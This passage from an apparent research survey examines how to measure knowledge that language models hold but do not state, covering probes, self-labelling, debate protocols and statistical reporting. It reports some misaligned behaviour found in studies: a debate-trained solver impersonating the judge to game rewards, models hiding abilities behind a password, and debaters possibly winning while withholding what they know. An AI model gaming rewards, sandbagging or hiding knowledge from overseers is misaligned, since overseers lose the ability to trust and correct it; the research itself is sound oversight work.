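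Imbalance is common in security work, where most of what a monitor checks is harmless. In another test, the models had to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from sequences that downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, the only method without correct labels for the task to exceed an AUROC of 0.75 was the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use that training set. It reached 0.87 on the 70B model but only 0.67 on the 8B model, where CCS with balanced training data reached 0.75. It is impressive that a probe trained on comparisons of numbers can detect malware at all, but the difference between the two models makes it hard to rely on.

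The labelled ceiling on this task may be too high. A weaker language model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones. A labelled probe could therefore learn to detect the weaker model's commands. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post on the same work, also attributes the low scores on balanced data to distracting features such as answer length.

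The third challenge was questions without a right answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low and political judgements in between. To measure this, they divided half the variance of the mathematics scores by the variance of an equal mixture of mathematics and political scores. The result is 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and it approaches 1 if the political scores cluster at the middle of the mathematics scores.

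Every method without correct labels scored below 0.6, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. CCS mainly separated mathematics from politics. A prompting method that repeatedly fed the model its own labels ended up labelling all the liberal answers as correct. An overseer therefore can't use such a method's confidence to find the questions the model knows the answer to. If G is computed over all the questions, the political ones add disagreements that don't reflect knowledge on either side.

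Combining CCS with labelled easy questions and using ensembles of many probes each helped sometimes but not reliably. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping similar contrast pairs and subtracting the averages within each group. This made no appreciable difference when Canavan and colleagues tried it on the problems with the professor's opinion. They did not test any method that fine-tunes the model.

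### Labels that a model supplies for itself

Fine-tuning can do much better than CCS without outside labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label a set of examples and then trained the model on those labels. They call the method internal coherence maximization, or ICM. It searches for the set of labels D with the highest value of

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

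P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the other labelled examples. It is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to the labels when predicting them this way. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem that are both labelled correct. α sets the balance between the two terms. Without I(D), giving every example the same label could score very well.

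The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions between labels. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls, it sometimes keeps the change, but less often as the search goes on. The final step is to fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

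| Task | Best CCS probe (%) | Trained on own labels, ICM (%) | Trained on external labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (checking mathematical solutions) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca (which reply is better) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The external labels were correct on the first two tasks, and each came from one human annotator on the third. The comparison favors CCS because Wen and colleagues used the correct answers to choose its best layer and direction.

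On TruthfulQA, a ceiling set by CCS would be 27.9 points below the same model's accuracy after training on its own labels. For a student with that accuracy, G would be −27.9 points, so it couldn't measure knowledge missing from the student's answers. The table doesn't include a linear probe trained on correct labels, and ICM, unlike a probe, changes the model's weights.

These results suggest a substitute for the fine-tuning ceiling instead. On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, ICM came within 1.1 points of training on correct labels. Wen and colleagues also tested it on a task that people do badly, identifying which of two blog posts was written by a man. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time on the test questions. ICM reached 79.7%, compared with 80.5% for training on the bloggers' self-reported gender. An overseer faces a similar situation, but without records to settle the answers.

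But ICM finds only concepts that already stand out to the model. When Wen and colleagues defined good poems as those that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing, which is reasonable because the model had no information about their taste. A second failure is harder to interpret. They trained reward models, which rate replies, from Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 comparisons. On two difficult sets of test questions, the reward model trained on human labels had an accuracy of 0.66, while most of the others were close to chance. Either the human labels taught the model something new, or ICM failed to bring out something the model already knew.

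Predictability doesn't clearly solve the problem that Farquhar and colleagues raised, either. Labels that sort statements by political leaning are also easy to predict from one another. Canavan and colleagues didn't run ICM, but the prompting method that classified liberal answers as correct is a similar method that takes less compute and often produces labels about as accurate.

### From easy questions to hard ones

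A probe trained on easy questions can't learn cues that are specific to the hard ones, so a gap on the hard questions is better evidence of latent knowledge than an equally large gap from one trained on labelled hard questions. But a probe trained only on easy questions may miss much of what the model knows. In the quirky models, the best probe of this kind recovered 75% of the gap on hard questions, though fine-tuning had taught those models the correct answers.

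Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report some of the most encouraging results for ordinary models in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained probes on statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions of those statements. The probes scored above chance on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, on four in Llama 3.1 8B and on all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. Above-chance accuracy can still be poor, but the trend suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently. When Bao and colleagues gave the 8B model random weights, probes on one topic had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes depended on what the model had learned in training.

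Probes trained on simple statements also worked on exam and trivia questions. On the MMLU exam questions, they generally had higher AUROCs than probes trained on MMLU itself. A probe trained on labels from the test's own subject matter is therefore not always the better ceiling. The MMLU probes may have overfitted, because they had about 4,000 training examples and each activation contained 4,096 numbers.

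On trivia, 55.3% of the 8B model's sampled answers were correct. A probe trained on simple statements accepted 80.3% of all the sampled answers. Of the answers it accepted, 64.1% were correct, so only about 20% of those it rejected were correct. The probe clearly detected something about the answers' quality, but more than a third of the answers it accepted were wrong.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025) reports much more negative results. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct on seven datasets, including trivia, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred well between similar sets of factual questions, but most other transfers failed. Training on six datasets didn't produce a good probe for the seventh, and neither did combining the directions of six separately trained probes or replacing the linear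 probe with a mixture of 16 small neural networks.

"Orthogonal" somewhat overstates these results, because Azizian and colleagues use it for directions with a cosine similarity below 0.5, or an angle of more than 60 degrees. Their task also differs from judging statements that someone else wrote. A model may make mistakes in biology because it lacks facts and in arithmetic because it miscalculates, so there may be no common sign of error for a probe to find.

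*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* tests difficulty more cleanly, because the facts stay the same while the number of steps grows. All the statements are about which country a city is in. Probes trained on single cities also worked on negated statements and on pairs of cities joined by "and". But a probe trained on statements that count how many of two cities are in a country had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82.

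An overseer with labels only for the two-city lists would therefore have set the ceiling close to chance on a task where a linear probe could do much better. This can happen even when the questions seem very similar, and the overseer could not detect it from the probe's excellent score on its own task. The paper suggests that the number of steps explains why Bao and colleagues found weaker transfer to exam and trivia questions than to simple logical changes. But the harder statements were also longer, which may account for part of the drop.

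The choice of layer can reverse how a probe ranks true and false statements. Between layers 4 and 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on statements about single cities was almost perfect on statements of that kind, but its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the same procedure produced a probe that worked on both. Someone choosing a layer by accuracy on the easy questions would not have seen this difference.

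A probe trained on questions that people can answer may learn to follow human belief instead of the truth, like the human simulator, and better transfer between known tasks can't fix this. Bao and colleagues accept that their probes probably capture an overlap between facts and widely held beliefs, and wonder how the probes would perform on a system that knows more than people do. Where people are mistaken and the model isn't, a probe that follows human belief would give the wrong answer. In the formula for G, r would then be low, even if it had been close to 1 on every question that anyone could check.

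## What does the comparison measure in debate?

In the experiments so far, the model gave its own answers, so it made sense to compare them with a probe's. In debate, the experimenter usually assigns each debater an answer to defend, so one of the two defends the wrong answer whatever it knows, and its statements aren't reports of what it believes. The output of a debate is the judge's verdict, which depends on the judge's ability as well as on what the debaters reveal.

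### From activations to transcript to verdict

Knowledge can go missing at two points. The debaters may leave it out of the transcript, or the judge may fail to use what the transcript contains. To separate the two losses, an experimenter can give the same transcripts to a stronger reader, one able to follow and check the arguments. If A_reader is the accuracy of that reader's verdicts and A_judge the accuracy of the judge's, then

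A_probe − A_judge = (A_probe − A_reader) + (A_reader − A_judge).

The first bracket is the loss between the debater's activations and the transcript, and the second is the loss between the transcript and the verdict. The two debaters are usually copies of one model, so a single probe serves for both. Here are three invented debates with the same raw gap of 16 points:

| Debate | Probe (%) | Strong reader (%) | Judge (%) | Lost before the transcript (points) | Lost by the judge (points) |
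|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 82 | 74 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 90 | 89 | 74 | 1 | 15 |
| C | 90 | 75 | 74 | 15 | 1 |

In debate A, half of the raw gap comes from the judge's errors, so the raw gap overstates how much the debate itself falls short. In debate B, nearly all of the gap comes from the judge's errors, so a better judge would close it without any change to the debaters. In debate C, the arguments leave out most of what the probe finds, so a better judge would help very little.

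PGR has the same fault. If the judge in debate A is right 70% of the time without debate, PGR_probe is (74 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.2. With the strong reader's verdicts on the same transcripts, it would be 0.6.

The strong reader may already know some of the answers. If it is right 80% of the time without the transcript, we can infer very little from its 82% in debate A about what the debaters revealed. Experimenters should therefore measure the accuracy of both the reader and the judge with and without the transcript. Either bracket can also be negative. For example, debaters who reason in writing before they argue may put more into the transcript than a probe on one activation vector can find.

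### When the judge can't read the text

Many debate experiments hide a text from the judge to create a difference in expertise. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used questions about short stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and each could quote from the story in two speeches. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts.

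Arnesen and colleagues had the model debate itself, sampled two versions of each speech, and trained the model to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in the side it argued for. No step rewarded the model for being right. The fully trained model won 67% of its debates against other versions from the same training run, while the version from before this stage won 31%. The judge's accuracy on 433 test questions was 4 points higher with the fully trained debaters.

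The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. Training a consultant to be more persuasive didn't make the judge more accurate. The table gives the judge's accuracy averaged over the stages of training.

| What the judge saw | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| A debate | 77 |
| Two consultants' speeches together, neither written in reply to the other | 75 |
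| Two consultants' speeches judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72 |
| One consultant's speeches | 68 |

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from showing the judge both sides. Replies to the opponent added little, and judges were just as accurate when each debater gave only one speech. After training, the debaters also quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before.

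In this experiment, the judge was a stronger model than the debaters and lacked only the story. A probe on a debater that has just read the story could reach high accuracy because the story is in the debater's input. Subtracting the judge's accuracy would then measure how much of the story's relevant content the quotations conveyed. It wouldn't measure latent knowledge in the sense that matters for oversight, because the experimenter could close the gap by giving the judge the story.

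Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. On three tasks with a hidden article, debate made most judges more accurate than answering without the article. But every judge, even Gemma 7B, the weakest, did best when it read the article itself. Such studies should report the judge's accuracy with the full text, because only a shortfall that remains when the judge has the text could reflect something the debater knows and the judge can't work out.

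### When the judge sees the same question

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tested debate without hidden information. Their nine tasks, with 128 questions each, included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges were that same model and three weaker ones. The researchers prompted the models to debate but didn't train them to.

Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every type of task, but the comparison with a judge answering alone was much less favorable. On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate made GPT-3.5 slightly more accurate, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Neither more rounds of debate nor choosing the most persuasive of four speeches helped significantly.

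The analysis also covered "open" debates, where one debater argues for the answer that the model gives when asked directly. That answer was right on 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden. Because it is the model's own answer, the ordinary probe-output gap applies to it. Judges noticed the model's wrong choices far more often in a debate than when they heard only that model's case, but they also accepted its correct choices somewhat less often.

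Later work has mostly supported this mixed picture and found conditions under which debate helps. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested human and AI judges on debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about obscure scientific and technological developments. The experimenters had about half of the human judges start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. GPT-5.2's rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be chance. The accuracy of a probe on Opus wouldn't depend on the judge, so the raw gap between probe and judge would be about 33 points wider with the human judges than with GPT-5.2.

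Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let a critic say whether it agreed with a proposed solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The critic had no assigned side, so its stance reflected its own judgement. The researchers scored critics and judges by macro-F1, which averages performance at identifying correct solutions and at identifying wrong ones. In three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the proposer.

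In those three pairings, the critic classified solutions better than the judge did. Judges who saw the critique scored within 3 points of the critic, so the second step lost almost nothing that the critic had stated. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, so it had no advantage to pass on. The judge gpt-oss-20B also verified solutions itself less often when it had a critic, in 16% to 31% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, compared with 67% to 82% without one. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), by the same researchers, adds a mathematics task and reports that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of capability.

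### Training on the verdicts

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues said that debate still needed to be tested in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran that test on difficult mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A solver wrote a solution, a critic argued against it, and a weaker model judged whether the final answer was right. Each verdict rewarded either the solver or the critic, and a single model was trained to play both roles.

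| Training signal | Solver's peak accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7 |
| Checking against correct answers | 77.3 |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between the other two methods, but its larger benefit was stability. With the judge alone, the solver learned to write text that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy fell as its rewards rose. Accuracy stayed stable when a critic was added, but the critic needed a word limit because without one it learned to win with long critiques.

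The 45% figure is measured from the accuracy of the solver trained by the judge alone, so it isn't comparable with the PGR from weak-to-strong training, which is measured from the supervisor's accuracy. The judge solved 66.7% of the problems on its own. With that as the floor, the solver trained by debate recovered 76% of the gap, and the one trained by the judge alone recovered 56%.

The solver chooses its own answer, so one could compare its accuracy with a probe's in the usual way. The critic is more relevant to the two-step split. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a critic separately on solutions from a fixed model, using correct labels. It learned to classify the solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it for correct classifications, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

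A model may recognize that a solution is wrong and still fail to convince the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge may be too stubborn, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from. The critiques may also have been poor. Having a strong reader evaluate the same critiques would help distinguish these explanations. The correct labels may also partly explain the critic's success at classifying.

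### Why judge accuracy is a poor way to compare protocols

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to ranking oversight schemes by the judge's accuracy. A scheme in which a model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it would beat most others on this measure, even though it involves no oversight, because current models usually choose honestly. On a sample of school mathematics questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer over 90% of the time.

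The objection applies equally to the gap between a probe and a judge. If a probe on that model reached 92%, the gap would be less than 2 points, and the scheme would seem to elicit nearly all of the model's knowledge, even though the comparison would not catch a model that chose to lie.

They propose the agent score difference instead:

ASD = log p_true − log p_false.

Here p_true is the probability that the judge assigns to the correct answer after a model has argued for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge assigns to the wrong answer after the model has argued for that one. If the two are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is 0.29. A judge who believes everything assigns a probability of 1 in both cases, so the ASD is zero. The ASD therefore measures how much a model gains by arguing for the truth. When identical models debate simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript in either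 case, so the ASD measures the judge's accuracy.

Their experiment used a second version of the score that avoids infinite values. It simplifies to 2(p_true − p_false), so halving it gives the difference in the judge's probabilities. The judge was GPT-4o mini, and several stronger models debated 100 school mathematics questions.

| Protocol | ASD (second version) | p_true − p_false |
|---|---|---|
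| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Judge answers alone | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One model argues, judge asks nothing | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy with questions from the judge, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

Debate did best, but only slightly better than the judge answering alone. Consultancy did far worse than either, so the fact that debate beat it in both 2024 studies is weak evidence for debate. The experiment was small, and its models lied only because they were prompted to.

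A high ASD means that the model would score better by being honest, but the ASD doesn't measure latent knowledge. The experimenters tell the model which answer to defend, so the ASD can be high even on a question that the model couldn't have answered. A probe may indicate whether the model knows the answer.

### Debaters arguing against their own beliefs

If debaters argue better for what they believe, then a transcript may reveal their beliefs even when an experimenter assigns the sides. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this with moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They measured belief from answers alone, asking four models each of 300 questions five times and taking each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped those on which any model changed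 its answer, which left 145.

Claude 3.5 Haiku judged all four models more persuasive when they argued for the side they believed. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model without knowing that model's beliefs, it rated the arguments against those beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

The judge's own opinions could explain much of the first result. In debates where both sides spoke at once, Haiku chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. Language models often share opinions, so the side a debater believed may have been the side Haiku already favored. To rule this out, one would have to look at the questions where the debater and the judge disagree.

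Carro and colleagues' measure of belief can't reveal knowledge that a model withholds, because it would count a false answer the model gives consistently as the model's belief. They call the method relatively weak. The questions also have no correct answers, so a probe can't be trained on correct labels.

### An experiment that seems to be missing

No published experiment appears to compare probes trained on correct labels with the verdicts on a debate-trained model. In the closest work, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They used a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements to score claims that the figure would have believed but that are false today.

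A prompt made the model answer in character but barely changed the probe's truth scores. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character moved the scores of the false claims only 5% of the way from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. More intensive character training moved them 12% of the way. It also made the model defend the claims in 62% of challenges, compared with 14% after the simpler fine-tuning.

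This suggests that prompting a debater to defend the wrong answer would leave the truth readable in its activations. Training a model to defend its assigned side might make the truth harder to read. But debate training may not teach the model any particular falsehood, because a debater defends correct answers about as often as wrong ones, whereas a character holds the same false beliefs throughout training.

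The missing experiment would use questions with known answers and show the judge everything the debaters can see. Researchers would record the debater's activations on each question before assigning the debater a side, and fit a probe to them. They would do this before and after debate training. The judge and a strong reader would each answer the same test questions with and without the transcript. If the probe's accuracy held steady during training while the transcripts improved the reader's accuracy less and less, the debaters would be learning to win with arguments that leave out what they know.

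## How should unelicited knowledge be measured and reported?

In the earlier example, the supervisor is right on 60% of the test questions and the student is right on 70%. The table shows the student's PGR for three ceilings, which are the accuracies that Burns and colleagues obtained with correct labels in the GPT-4 experiment.

| Ceiling | Accuracy (%) | PGR | Points left unrecovered |
|---|---|---|---|
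| Linear probe on the original model | 72 | 0.83 | 2 |
| Linear probe after fine-tuning on weak labels | 78 | 0.56 | 8 |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 82 | 0.45 | 12 |

The shortfall in the last row is six times the shortfall in the first.

The choice of ceiling matters less when comparing two schemes with the same supervisor. Suppose a second scheme produces a student with 65% accuracy. Its PGR is half the first student's under any fixed ceiling, because dividing its PGR by the first student's cancels the ceiling and leaves (65 − 60) / (70 − 60). The 78% ceiling is an exception, because each scheme would have its own.

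### What each ceiling may miss or add

| Ceiling | What it may miss | What it may add |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Information in a non-linear form, or at another layer or token | Cues learned from the labels |
| More flexible probe | Information at another layer or token | Cues, and computation that the model never did |
| Few-shot prompting with correct labels | Knowledge that a few examples don't bring out | The answer format, and any cue visible in a few examples |
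| Fine-tuning on correct labels | Knowledge lost through overfitting or poor training | New facts, rules and computation |
| Fine-tuning very few parameters | Knowledge that takes larger changes to bring out | Short rules and cues |

A linear probe can miss even facts that the model states reliably, as Mehri and Schütze found. A more flexible probe finds more, but it may do so by solving the task itself. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme case, in which each input is a string of bits, labelled by whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd or even. Given enough labelled strings, a suitable learning method can find the positions and then label every new string correctly. It needs only the raw strings to do this, so its perfect score is no evidence of what a model had computed.

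Few-shot prompting puts some correctly labelled examples in the prompt and does not change the weights. Burns and colleagues tried it with five examples on seven language tasks. It worked poorly at most model sizes, but with the largest models it became competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks. They suspect that the pretraining text contained similar tasks, which may help prompting more than fine-tuning. If so, a few-shot ceiling would be too low for knowledge that a model has inferred but that its pretraining text never states. *The Elicitation Game* tested elicitation methods on models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning was the best way to recover the ability without the password, and few-shot prompting worked moderately well.

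A ceiling set by fine-tuning on correct labels depends on which dataset the labels come from. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained reward models on weak labels from one dataset and tested them on others. The best method scored 5.45 points below a strong model trained on correct labels from the test domain. A strong model trained on correct labels from the original dataset scored 5.22 points below it, so weak supervision accounted for only 0.23 points of the gap and the rest came from the change of domain. When training and test data came from the same domain, students trained with the same method beat their supposed ceiling by 0.11 points on average.

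### Fine-tuning with very few parameters

Full fine-tuning adjusts billions of parameters, so it can add a lot of new knowledge. If training adjusts only a handful, most of any large improvement must come from what the model already contains. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) tested this by training small numbers of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The share recovered followed a logistic (S-shaped) curve across tasks, model sizes and model families.

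Training only thirteen parameters limits how many new facts a model can learn. At 16 bits each, the parameters hold 208 bits. Storing the answers to 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions that the model can't predict takes about 1,000 bits, so training can't store them all, however long it lasts. If the model could respond to a prompt in eight ways, selecting the task we want takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which the parameters could easily store. They could also store a short rule, such as rejecting statements that contain "always", so the restriction guards against new facts much better than against new cues.

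Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained exactly that many parameters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each one scales a fixed random change to the model's weights. The model then solved school mathematics problems from GSM8K:

| Training method | No training (%) | 13 parameters (%) | 120 parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers | 76 | 91 | 95 |
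| Supervised training on example solutions | 76 | 83 | 84 |

With 13 parameters, the ceiling could be 83% or 91%, depending on the training method. Morris and colleagues suggest that a reward contains only information about success, while an example solution also contains wording and other details that use up a small update's capacity. This problem should be smaller when the label is a single YES or NO.

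The starting accuracy is just as uncertain. In another set of results in the same paper, the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters on harder problems, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15. Park and colleagues had measured 91.6% for this model with no training, by letting it answer without options. A better prompt could probably also have brought out most of the 15 points. That supports calling the gain elicitation, but it also means the amount "unelicited" at the start depended heavily on how the experimenters prompted the model.

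Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance in mathematics, the only domain they tested. They mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. So a low score after training few parameters may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that eliciting the knowledge takes a larger change to the model.

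Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the information absorbed in training directly. As a model sees each labelled example for the first time, its loss in bits is the cost of encoding the label with the model's current predictions. Their measure, EDL, is

EDL = (sum of these first-time costs over n examples) − n × (average loss of the final model on test examples).

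Two models that train on the same 100 yes-or-no labels and end with the same test loss of 0.2 bits can have very different EDLs. If the first model guesses on 5 examples, with a loss of 1 bit each, and then predicts as well as it ever will, its EDL is 5 + 95 × 0.2 − 100 × 0.2 = 4 bits. If the second guesses on 80 examples before it improves, its EDL is 80 + 20 × 0.2 − 100 × 0.2 = 64 bits. The first model needed much less information from the labels, which suggests that it already had most of the ability. Random labels give an EDL of about zero because nothing in them helps on the test.

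*Bits That Count* applied this measure to several model families and found that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching, sometimes a few bits from a single example. In a causal check, Donoway and colleagues first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication in one notation, and found that a related task then took 10 to 100 times less information to learn. But a low EDL doesn't prove prior knowledge, since a simple cue also takes little information to learn. Early training can also consist mostly of learning the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens.

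### What a net gap of 22 questions conceals

Subtracting one accuracy from another discards most of the evidence, however well chosen the ceiling is. Villuri and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,200 logic questions. The model got 1,118 right and a probe got 1,140 (95.0%), a gap of 22 questions, or 1.8 percentage points.

They also report that the probe was right on 63.4% of the model's 82 errors, which is 52 questions. The other 1,088 of the probe's correct answers must be ones that the model also got right, so the probe missed 30 that the model answered correctly. That fills in the whole table:

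| | Probe right | Probe wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 1,088 | 30 | 1,118 |
| **Model wrong** | 52 | 30 | 82 |
| **Total** | 1,140 | 60 | 1,200 |

A gap of 22 could have come from a probe that corrected 22 of the 82 errors and made no new ones, or from one that corrected all 82 and made 60 new ones.

The probe, the model's answer, or both were right on 1,170 questions (97.5%), so the probe's accuracy isn't an upper limit on what the two contain together. But that figure overestimates knowledge, because whenever the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. A coin toss would correct 41 of the model's 82 errors on average, so the probe's 52 corrections don't represent 52 answers that the model knew and failed to give.

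Agreement between the probe and the model should also be compared with the agreement expected by chance. They were both right or both wrong on 93% of the questions, but two systems this accurate would match on 89% even if their errors were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, is only 0.39. Still, the probe was more likely to fail on questions the model got wrong: both were wrong on 30 questions, compared with about 4 if their errors were unrelated.

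### A reporting procedure

These problems suggest the following order of work for an experiment with known answers.

| Step | Conclusion it protects |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the questions, labels and training settings | The scores will hold on new questions |
| 2. Record the answer, answer margin and probe score for each question | Part of the gap can be closed only by reading the activations |
| 3. Add text-only and weaker-model baselines | The extra information comes from the strong model |
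| 4. Vary the number of labels | The labels brought out knowledge instead of teaching it |
| 5. Report a table of agreements with confidence intervals | The probe corrects more errors than it makes, by more than chance |
| 6. Give a range of ceilings | The verdict on the oversight doesn't rest on one choice of ceiling |

The first step covers decisions that look harmless, such as when to stop training. On their language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping the student's training when its accuracy on the correct labels peaked raised PGR by about 15 percentage points over training to the end. They call this cheating, because a real overseer wouldn't have those labels. In the example at the start of this section, with a ceiling of 82%, a gain of that size would add about 3 points to the student's accuracy. The same applies to choosing a probe's layer. Mehri and Schütze fixed their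 probe's size and penalty in advance and chose its layer using only training data. If the questions come in families, some whole families should be held out of training, as Villuri and colleagues did with their argument patterns.

For the second step, the experimenter should fit a slope and an offset to the answer margin with the same labels as the probe, because otherwise a misplaced threshold will look like hidden knowledge. Sampling the model's answers at random can create the same false impression. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes a true-or-false test in which the model's probability of giving the right answer varies evenly from 1/3 to 1 across questions. The expected accuracy is 67% if each answer is sampled from the model's probabilities, and 75% if the model always gives the likelier answer. Comparing a probe with sampled answers would count this 8-point difference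 as unelicited knowledge, although it comes only from the random sampling. Miller recommends using the probabilities themselves where possible. For answers that need written reasoning, he suggests averaging several samples per question.

For the third step, Villuri and colleagues compared the probe on the 0.6-billion-parameter model with two text-only baselines. Word overlap between the premises and the conclusion had an AUROC of 0.759, and a classifier on a separate text encoder had 0.642, both well below the probe's. The probe's AUROC was still 0.897 when the valid and invalid conclusions used essentially the same words, so word choice can't explain most of its success.

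In a weak-to-strong experiment, the supervisor is a natural weaker-model baseline. If a probe on the supervisor's activations, trained on the same correct labels, scores 70% and the probe on the strong model scores 72%, only two points clearly depend on having the stronger model. The other ten points above the supervisor's own 60% accuracy may be knowledge that the supervisor also leaves unstated, or something both probes learned from the labels. Neither would show that the oversight failed to draw on the strong model's greater knowledge.

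For the fourth step, Whitney and colleagues compare the raw bit strings with a second representation, a copy of each label with some flipped at random. A probe on the noisy copies reaches its best accuracy at once, while a probe on the raw strings starts at chance and eventually becomes perfect as labels are added. The noisy copies therefore look better until the probe has enough labels to learn from the raw strings, so testing at a single training-set size can give the wrong ranking. Whitney and colleagues propose setting a target performance and counting the labels needed to reach it. A low count is evidence of existing knowledge only if the text-only baseline doesn't improve as quickly.

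*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) also compares the student with a strong model trained only on the limited set of correct labels available. It divides that model's excess error (its error above the lowest achievable) by the student's, so excess errors of 8% and 10% give a ratio of 0.8. If the ratio is below 1, the overseer would do better to train on the few correct labels alone, however high the PGR.

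### Intervals and a range of ceilings

Intervals should use the fact that the model and the probe answer the same questions. If the probe corrects b of the model's errors and gets c of its correct answers wrong, out of n questions, the standard error of the gap is approximately

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

With b = 52, c = 30 and n = 1,200, the standard error is 0.75 percentage points, and the paired 95% confidence interval for the 1.8-point gap runs from about 0.4 to 3.3. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of questions would give an interval from just below zero to 3.7.

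Even the paired interval may be too narrow. Villuri and colleagues' questions come from 30 argument patterns with 40 questions each, and results on questions that share a pattern are likely to be correlated. Miller found that allowing for such groups made standard errors up to three times larger on real benchmarks. Here, an increase of about a quarter would make the interval include zero. The four totals in the table don't show how the errors are distributed across patterns, so the report should also give the counts for each pattern. When Villuri and colleagues compared the probe with the answer margin, they did allow for the patterns by resampling whole patterns.

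McNemar's test checks whether b and c differ by more than chance. For 52 and 30 the p-value is about 0.02, again ignoring the patterns. The library *evalci* (2026) uses an exact version of the test when b + c is below 25, and also reports an interval for the gap. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) has a usable layout that gives the four counts, the test, an interval and kappa for each comparison of two chatbots. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's approach beyond two systems, so it can be used to compare the answers, the margin, the probe and the baselines all at once.

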